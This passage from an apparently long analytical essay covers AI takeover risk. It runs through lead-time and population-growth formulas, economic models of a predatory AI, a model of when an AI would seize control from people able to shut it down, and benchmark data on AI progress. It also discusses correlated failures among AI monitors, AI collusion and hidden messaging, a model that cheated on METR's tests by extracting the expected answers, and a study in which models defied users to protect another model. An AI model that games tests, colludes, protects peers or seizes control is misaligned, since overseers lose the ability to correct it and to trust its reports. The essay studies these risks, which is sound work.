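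2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how strongly the result depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times |
| Half a month | 4 times | 256 times |

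A leader escapes its rivals only if its ability doubles much faster than they catch up. The rivals can also combine. By Hendrycks's condition for restraining a leader, four equal rivals together outweigh it until its lead exceeds two doubling times, and sixteen outweigh it until its lead exceeds four. Doubling the number of rivals therefore makes up for only one more doubling of the leader's ability.

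The formula assumes that nobody copies or steals. If the second developer obtained the leader's model, the lead would disappear at once, and even published hints would shorten it. The formula also doesn't show how the chosen measure translates into power in a conflict. An AI with 256 times its rival's score might be 256 times as powerful, only slightly more powerful, or powerful enough to cross a decisive threshold.

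It also assumes steady doubling, which is much of what the two sides dispute. A more general model lets ability *A* grow at a rate proportional to *A*^*k*, where *k* measures how well ability turns into further ability. With *k* = 1, doubling is steady, and a four-month lead always makes the leader more capable by the same factor. With *k* = ½, ability grows as the square of time, so the leader is four times as capable as its rival after eight months but only 1.23 times as capable after forty. With *k* = 2, ability in the model becomes infinite on a definite date. A leader four months ahead is 1.33 times as capable as its rival one year before that date, and 5 times as capable one month before it.

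No real quantity becomes infinite, but the last case shows why believers in fast takeoff do not find a close race reassuring. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side of the debate write down its own curve of returns on investment, so that everyone could see which historical observations would count against that curve.

### Could today's small leads widen?

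The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks they could. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If AI speeds up AI research enormously, a lead of the same few months will represent far more progress. In the table, cutting the doubling time from four months to half a month turns a four-month lead from a twofold advantage into a 256-fold one.

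Cotra expects people to rely increasingly on AI for protection against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's AI far surpassed all others, only that AI could defend anyone against it. The company could then hold great power over the army and police that depended on its product, or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to design weapons.

There are good reasons to doubt that doubling times will become extremely short. Today's models produce words far more slowly than a processor performs calculations, because each word takes an enormous number of calculations. Training a large new model has usually taken months, and companies also need time to build chips, power plants and data centres. If developing a new model takes two months of research followed by four months of training, AI that made the research a million times faster would only cut the total from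 six months to four. Progress also tends to require ever larger inputs, since each further improvement in a model's predictions has needed a multiple of the previous computing power.

Some improvements can be made without a new model, though. Developers can improve the software around a model in days, and an AI that learned new skills while working would not have to wait for retraining. Better algorithms might also shorten training. A half-month doubling time is therefore conceivable, but the slow steps would have to get faster too.

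A leader also has to use its advantage before the others catch up. Sabotaging rivals' computers might take days, but winning elections or buying up the world's supply of chips would probably take years, and a four-month lead would be of little use for that unless it grew. Rivals with good computer security are therefore a stronger check on the leader than rivals who are equally close behind but easy to hack.

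### Strength in numbers

The formula treats each developer's AI as a single system with one level of ability. An AI can also become more powerful by having more copies, and *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of them. New agents join when attempts to obtain resources succeed, and the environment's defences remove others. If agents work alone, the population grows only when each individual is capable enough. If they collaborate, the population grows once it passes a critical size, even if no individual becomes more capable.

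Suppose, for example, that defenders shut down 10% of the agents each day. Suppose also that the agents create enough new ones each day to enlarge the group by 0.1% for every agent in it, because a larger group finds more ways in. A group of 50 would add 5% a day and lose 10%, so it would shrink, while a group of 200 identical agents would add 20% and lose 10%, so it would grow. The critical size is 100, and it would rise to 200 if defenders shut down 20% a day.

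Similarly, animals that need company to find mates or fight off predators can die out in a small group where a large one would thrive. A safety test on ten AI agents could therefore give a false sense of security about ten thousand. *Ecology of AI Agents* proposes that developers enlarge populations gradually and estimate the critical size before reaching it, based on how ability rises with numbers. The estimate depends on that trend continuing, which it might not if agents collaborate less well in larger groups.

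Geist and colleagues offer their three ecological indicators as a tool for AI governance. Such models cover whether an AI population spreads. They don't cover what a dominant AI would do with people it no longer had to fear, which is a question about incentives.

### A thief that wants repeat business

Economists have long studied how the strong treat the weak. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies their ideas to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson goes through four cases, most of them worse for people than the one before.

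In the first case, governments can still punish the AI. The AI would gain more from stealing zinc than from buying it, but if caught it would lose more than it could gain either way. People will punish a theft only if punishing it harms them less than letting it go. If they would lose 8 units from the theft and 3 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 12 from punishing it, the AI can steal freely. Even a government that can beat the AI may therefore have to tolerate many small thefts.

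In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs of equal strength control other areas. People who lose everything can move their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI now has a reason to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Write *S* for what it gains from taking everything at once, *T* for what it gains each year from skimming, and *s* for the little it can still get each year after people leave. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit next year, so that a patient AI has a *δ* close to 1. Skimming pays if

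*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the AI skims if *δ* is at least 0.5. At *δ* = 0.9, skimming is worth 60 units in total and stealing is worth 28.

In the third case, the AI has no rivals, or the rivals collude. People are trapped, but they still produce less after a total theft, because they have no reason to make zinc that they will lose. The same inequality applies, and a patient AI taxes people instead of ruining them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country benefits from its prosperity. The AI might promise to limit its taxes so that people invest more. Even so, Thompson acknowledges that the AI might enslave people and would then care for them only as far as this increased their output.

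In the fourth case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has made, so it pays in advance for people to make more. This arrangement works if the AI would rather wait for the zinc than ignore people. Thompson borrows the case from a study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

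Each result depends on something different:

| Case | Why the AI holds back | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Theft costs more than it brings | Punishing costs people less than the theft |
| Rival AIs | People would leave | People can move, and a rival takes less |
| One dominant AI | Ruined people produce little | The AI is patient and keeps its hold |
| Payment in advance | There is nothing to steal yet | The AI will wait, and cannot force people to work |

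Thompson concludes that full predation happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. Thompson expects AIs to be patient, since backups would give them no natural lifespan. But even an AI with no natural lifespan could lose its income to a rival. If an AI with *δ* = 0.9 had an even chance each year of losing its territory, a unit of zinc next year would be worth only 0.45 units now, and in the example it would steal everything. Rivalry therefore protects people in the second case only as long as it leaves each AI reasonably secure in its own position.

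### When the AI can replace people

The last three cases share the weaker assumption that people will keep producing something the AI wants and has no better way to get. Thompson defends this with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at everything, its time might be better spent designing spacecraft than mining zinc, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to people.

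Comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and lorries appeared, but their work was often worth less than their feed and stabling. People need farmland, water and energy, and an AI might have other uses for all of these.

Suppose the AI in Thompson's third case can also clear people off the land and build machines to do their work. The machines take 40 units to build and then bring in 7 a year, compared with 6 from taxing people. At *δ* = 0.9, the extra unit each year is worth 10 in total, so the AI keeps taxing. At *δ* = 0.99, it is worth 100, so the AI replaces the people. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but if machines bring in even slightly more than people do, a patient enough AI will replace them.

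Lo and Zhao's model of mutual dependence fails at much the same point, because people lose their protection when AI can repair itself. Thompson does consider an AI that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that if it harmed people by accident, for example through pollution, they could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what people could pay an AI that needs nothing from them. Such an AI might also want ore without needing miners, and treating the miners badly would not reduce the amount of ore it could get.

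### Patience before and after a takeover

Patience can be dangerous at an earlier stage too. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that people can still switch off. It earns one unit at each step, and at each step there is a chance *p* that people shut it down for good. It can instead seize control at a one-off cost *C*, after which it is safe forever. If *γ* is its patience, on the same scale as Thompson's *δ*, the two choices are worth

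cooperating: 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

seizing control: *γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With a 1% chance of shutdown and *γ* = 0.99, cooperating is worth about 50 units and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost, so the AI gains by taking over if the cost is below about 49. With *γ* = 0.9, cooperating is worth slightly more than seizing control, even if a takeover costs nothing. Saklakov concludes that a far-sighted AI with no built-in objection to harming people would usually have a reason to confront them. People who understood this would try to shut it down first, so there could be no stable peace.

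Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, then in the same example an attempt would be worthwhile only with a slightly better than 50% chance of success, even if it had no other downside. Rival AIs and strong defences could keep the chance below that level, which would protect people more directly than giving them somewhere to flee. But Saklakov has no formal result for several AIs, and notes that two might join forces against people.

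Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted could backfire by encouraging them to grab everything at once. Saklakov's calculation suggests that short-sightedness would make them less likely to seize control. The two claims are compatible because Thompson's trapped taxpayers have already lost the power to switch anything off. An impatient AI would be less inclined than a patient one to take control. If it did, it would be more destructive than a patient AI, which might rule carefully.

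### What rivalry costs

Rivalry among AIs could contain each of them and still go badly for people. Hendrycks argues that competition favours whichever systems help their owners win, and his argument applies even if every AI starts out well-meaning. In a simple example, two groups of AIs start out equally large. One puts all its resources into growth and expands by 10% in each period, while the other spends a tenth of its resources on helping people and expands by 9%. Even if nobody attacks the helpful group or changes its values, its share of the total falls from 50% to 29% after 100 periods and to about 1% after 500.

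The result would be different if helping people brought an AI at least as many resources as it used, for instance because customers preferred helpful AIs, or if every AI had to spend the same share of its resources on people. A single well-meaning AI with no rivals could go on spending a tenth of its resources on people indefinitely. But if it was wrong about what was good for them, nothing outside it could correct the mistake, whereas in a world with many AIs, a better one might replace a flawed one.

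Hanson is less troubled by the gradual loss of influence. He points out that every generation has lost control of the world to the next, and preventing this seems to him very hard and not obviously worthwhile. His argument will not reassure anyone who mainly wants humans to keep some influence.

Competition between companies leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe, even before any AI is powerful. Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but this would tighten the race. She prefers requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would check that companies comply.

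In a 2007 talk, transcribed by a reader of Grace's summary, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested a large ecology of AIs and humans under a shared constitution, which would keep rivalry but limit what it rewards. People might be too slow to monitor the AIs, but the AIs could monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules. If the constitution required every AI to spend a tenth of its resources on people, the helpful ones would no longer fall behind. Like Hendrycks's AI Leviathan, the scheme would fail if one AI could overpower all the others, or if the AIs agreed among themselves to ignore the rules.

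## Measurements of how fast AI improves and how close rivals are

The value of a lead depends on lead time and doubling time, and researchers now measure both. Their figures vary with the test, and some tests are starting to become too easy to measure the newest models well.

### How long each model has led

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of the tests. This lets it compare models from different years, even if the older tests are trivial for the newer model. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the software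 tasks that a model could complete.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

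Some of those changes were tiny. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, ProPakistani reported. Under the five-point rule, one point corresponds to tasks about 15% longer. Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 156 to 167, so the order may not have changed. This uncertainty doesn't help the argument's fourth step, though, because a leader that researchers can barely tell apart from the runner-up has a peer.

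The seven-week figure refers to how long a model stays in first place. A company can stay ahead longer than any of its models, because a model also loses first place when its own developer releases a better one.

### How far behind the others are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by months, as do Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Epoch AI measures both gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and counts the days since a released closed model first reached the open model's score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites two more estimates.

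| Models | Lag behind the leaders | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (from 4 to 14) | Epoch AI | About the end of 2025 |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 months | Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 |
| GLM 5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | November 2026 |
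| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days | Raschka | 3 December 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo, from the United States | 177 days | Raschka | 3 December 2026 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. The seven-month average covers several years, including the worst gap of 14 months, while Raschka's 93 days applies only to the best open-weight model at the time. The day of measurement also matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because a released model doesn't change. Measuring only on release days therefore makes followers look closer than they usually are.

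Estimates also disagree because scores can be converted into months in different ways. The average gap of four months that Epoch AI found corresponded to 8 points on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so a conversion based on OpenAI's progress would roughly double the lag. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to do well on tests, which would make the real gap wider than the measured one.

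The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months, but this projection depends on whether tighter American control over renting advanced chips in Asia and better protection against distillation hold Chinese developers back. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people in the industry believe Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those companies deny it.

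If the belief is right, the followers are close partly because the leaders sell access to the models the followers copy. If a leader kept its best model private, followers couldn't copy it this way, and the leader's lead could grow even if its own progress didn't speed up.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. It hires professionals to do software tasks, times them, and records how often each AI model succeeds at the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

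The horizon averages over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The 131-day estimate was 165 days before METR changed its set of tasks, so such trends depend substantially on which tasks are in the test. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's October 2026 data gave a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

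That is METR's latest figure, but it includes no model added after May 2026. The last model added was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 17 hours and a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long.

Cheating has made the problem worse. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model it had examined in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a sound measurement.

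Progress also comes in jumps, and their size depends on the measure used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Claude Mythos Preview's ECI score into a time horizon of 87 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours two months earlier, so this would be nearly three doublings. METR measured 17 hours, which is about half a doubling, and even the top of its range is well below 87. Conversions between the two measures are likely to have errors of this size.

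The sharpest criticism of these figures is that real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use among their own staff. Naam calculates that models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

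A difference of up to tenfold would not be surprising, because METR times people who are new to a project, and they work much more slowly than an expert who knows it well. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that the figure for OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the usual extrapolations predict. If useful ability is doubling more slowly than test scores, a lead of a few weeks is worth even less than the scores imply.

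### Models that nobody outside has tested

All the figures for leads and lags come from released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026.

Metavert reports METR's rough estimate of the gap between public models and the best models inside companies. In February and March 2026, the best public models could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. METR thought three to four hours was more likely for the best models inside companies. The gap is one to one and a half doublings in task length, or roughly four to six months of progress at 129 days per doubling.

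If only one company had such a model, its lead would be several times longer than the public record suggests, but if all the leading companies had one, the gap between them might still be the same few weeks. Most governments can't tell which is the case, and public scores don't show it.

### AI doing AI research

People who expect a fast takeoff think doubling times will shrink once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff.

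One estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers still led the work and used AI mainly as an assistant.

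There are several reasons for caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The doubling appears on an index of tasks whose results are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

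Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a company doesn't move 12 times as fast just because each person finishes certain tasks 12 times as fast.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research, choosing experiments, on its own. They set eight AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a model on. The model under test proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same second model always wrote and ran the code. Every attempt had 40 hours on a single powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

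Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert did in 40. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

The newest models reach a good result much sooner than older ones, but the quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' chosen solutions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found none. The models adjusted, combined or modified existing methods. The human experts did the same, which suggests that 40 hours on one chip is a poor setting for original work by either group.

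The models also had weaknesses in judgement. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Real research seldom comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, but the drop could be due to chance because there were so few problems.

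These results are consistent with each other if AI is improving quickly at searching among known methods but not at finding new ones. Such an AI would help a company a lot, because much of the daily work of AI research is adjusting and recombining existing methods. It is less clear whether the acceleration can reinforce itself, because it might stall once the known methods run out, unless people keep supplying new ones or the next models learn to find them.

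### What a seven-week lead is worth

With a lead time of 49 days and a doubling time of 129 days, the lead-time formula gives

2^(49 ÷ 129) ≈ 1.3

So a typical leader could complete tasks about 30% longer than those its nearest rival could complete. Under Hendrycks's condition, four equal rivals together would outweigh the leader unless ability doubled in less than 25 days, which is about five times as fast as METR's trend. On these numbers, the fourth step of the argument is false today, at least for released models.

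The result is only a rough guide, because it combines the lead from one index with the doubling time from another, and neither measures power in a conflict. A median also gives little information about exceptional cases, such as GPT-4's year-long lead, and the argument is about an exceptional case.

The formula would stop applying if one developer sped up and the others did not. Suppose two companies start level, and one doubles its models' ability every 65 days while the other takes 129. After a year, the faster company's models would have about seven times the ability of the other's. METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings can't show whether the other leading developers have accelerated as much. Studying two or three of them with comparable access would be a far better test of whether leads are about to widen than another year of public scores. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically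 accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Forecasts and human timescales

Other extrapolations give similar or slightly later dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. If the trend holds, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

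When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing mathematical model of AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that progress on eight small problems carries over to full-scale research.

Some recent forecasts were too low and others too high. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as thezvi notes, whereas METR's best estimate for Anthropic is about twofold. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in 2025, overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Much depends on how quickly skill at tasks with checkable answers spreads to messier work.

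All the dates in these extrapolations fall well within one human generation, which lasts 25 to 30 years, so they are too soon for natural selection to help us. Laws can change faster than genes, but they still change slowly compared with AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. If the length of tasks that AI can do kept doubling every 129 days, it would double nine times in that period, going from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take more than two years.

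A law proposed today that took as long as the AI Act would come into force just in time if superintelligence arrived in mid-2030, but more than a year too late if it arrived in late 2028.

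## Experiments and incidents with many AI systems

The leading developers are close enough in capability that their AIs could in principle restrain one another. For that to happen, the AIs have to be independent, so that whatever defeats or corrupts one doesn't do the same to the rest. They also need some reason to oppose each other instead of colluding and sharing the gains.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

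Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked for these using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer.

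When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random between the wrong options. Among the 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer or a basic design raised agreement, by seven or eight percentage points each in the larger group. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they had different developers and designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

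Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. The researchers compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Their measure of similarity is zero if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it rises as the models' mistakes become more alike. If this trend still holds for today's much stronger models, the AIs best able to restrain a leading AI are also the most likely to share its blind spots.

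These figures may exaggerate how alike the models are, because a misleading question can lead even unrelated models to the same wrong answer. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed similar data from 72 and 451 models. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, the unexplained agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the 2025 study, so the challenge comes partly from a researcher behind the earlier result.

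Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they appeared unrelated, though they probably share much of their design and training. A mistake that every model in the sample makes looks just like a hard question. The OpenAI models looked more alike once the sample included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues can't say which reading of the full data is right.

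If every monitor misses a dangerous AI's attack, the attack succeeds, whether the monitors missed it because they had similar training or because it was hard to spot. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because using a wider range of models helps only if similar training caused the mistake.

Other recent results are also hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. The errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. These correlations probably overstate the models' similarity, because forecasters who independently give an event a 70% chance will all be wrong in the same direction if it doesn't happen. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

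Researchers have also claimed that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) rechecks that claim. Of the pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% were similar enough to count as convergent under the original threshold. The paper does not settle whether the uniformity is real, but it finds that changing the prompt makes answers more varied.

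### Why copies of one model resemble a single organism

Copies of the same model are much less independent than different models are. Suppose *N* forecasters make errors that correlate with one another at *ρ*. They are worth only as much as this number of fully independent forecasters:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, even a very large group is worth no more than 1/*ρ* independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth hardly any more. The market of ten copies was right 68% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70%. Forty copies did no better.

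Mixing models helped, but only to a limited extent. Across four families of small models, errors correlated at 0.68 within a family and at 0.40 between families. At 0.40, ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 2.5. The last section counted four equal rivals against a leader as four. If their failures correlated at 0.40, they would be equivalent to fewer than two independent rivals, at least in a contest that depended on noticing what the leader was doing.

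The effect on safety checks can be large. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and suppose their misses correlate as the errors did in this experiment:

| The two monitors | Correlation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% |
| Different model families | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Copies of one model | 0.68 | 7.1% |

A second copy of the same monitor therefore adds little protection.

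Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to a late stage of training in which developers teach a model to give answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Developers use this training to make models helpful and safe, so they may be improving each model's behaviour while making the models more alike. However, the questions tend to mislead people, which may have inflated the correlations.

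Farmers face a similar problem when they plant genetically uniform crops. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize harvest. Most of the country's maize had inherited the same trait, which made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but left the plants vulnerable to the fungus. Although there were billions of plants, the fungus had to overcome only one kind of defence. In the same way, a trick that fools one copy of an AI model will probably fool most of the others.

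In one respect, copies of a model are even less like a population than the maize was. Identical maize plants still compete for light and water, whereas copies of a model may have no reason to compete and can take over one another's work. They are more like the cells of one body, which share their genes and mostly cooperate. But uniformity can also help defenders, who may be able to use one flaw to stop every copy at once, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Copies also don't always behave alike, and giving them different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.60 to 0.44.

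### When AIs compete and when they collude

Even fully independent AIs might gain more by cooperating with one another than by competing. Companies have the same temptation, and Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, review when they give in to it. Collusion is easiest under these conditions:

- A small group deals with one another repeatedly and can see one another's moves.
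- Everyone in the group stands to gain a lot.
- Newcomers find it hard to enter the market.
- Members can detect and punish anyone who breaks the agreement.
- Outside supervision is weak.

Several of these conditions already hold for advanced AI. It has only a few leading developers, and entering the field costs billions of dollars. The developers' agents could also interact with one another far more often than human managers do.

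Idowu and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and others in which simple programs set prices in a simulated market, each learning by trial and error which prices earned it the most. The programs came to charge more than they would have under competition, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't send each other messages.

In a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues, competing platforms learned to collude. The researchers then penalised any platform whose price rose above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and almost disappeared when it was large. Regulators could do the same fairly easily for prices, because anyone can see them, but it would be much harder to penalise AIs for agreeing to ignore one another's misconduct.

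Governments have found other ways to break up collusion. In a sealed-bid auction, a member of a cartel can undercut the others without them finding out straight away. When a fourth mobile phone operator entered the French market in 2012, the three existing ones stopped holding back cheap plans. Many countries also pardon the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission.

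Idowu and colleagues suggest similar rewards for AI agents that report collusion, and agents whose only job is to look for it. But a developer can alter a punished agent slightly and release it under a new name. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text, and supervisors may struggle to tell harmful collusion from useful teamwork.

The rules for how AIs interact can matter as much as the AIs themselves. Begin and colleagues told some of their ten agents to push wrong answers, then let the group either debate or bet. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

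| Group of ten | Correct after debate | Correct after betting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 honest, 1 dishonest | 74% | 68% |
| 5 honest, 5 dishonest | 67% | 59% |
| 1 honest, 9 dishonest | 44% | 60% |

Debate worked better than betting while at least half the agents were honest, but it collapsed when nearly all were dishonest. Betting did better then, partly because it was expensive to move the price far from where the other agents had set it. An honest minority therefore has more influence if agents have to give something up to mislead the group.

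### Do AIs favour one another?

Companies increasingly use AI to check the work of other AI, so bias in the checker could weaken one of the main restraints on powerful systems. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time, although the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51% on a multiple-choice version with known answers.

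This isn't necessarily loyalty, because a marker that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will accept it from anyone. The test also compared AIs only with other AIs, so it doesn't show that they favor AIs over people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that all eight models it tested sometimes acted against their users' instructions to protect another model, without being asked to protect it.

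### The attack on Hugging Face

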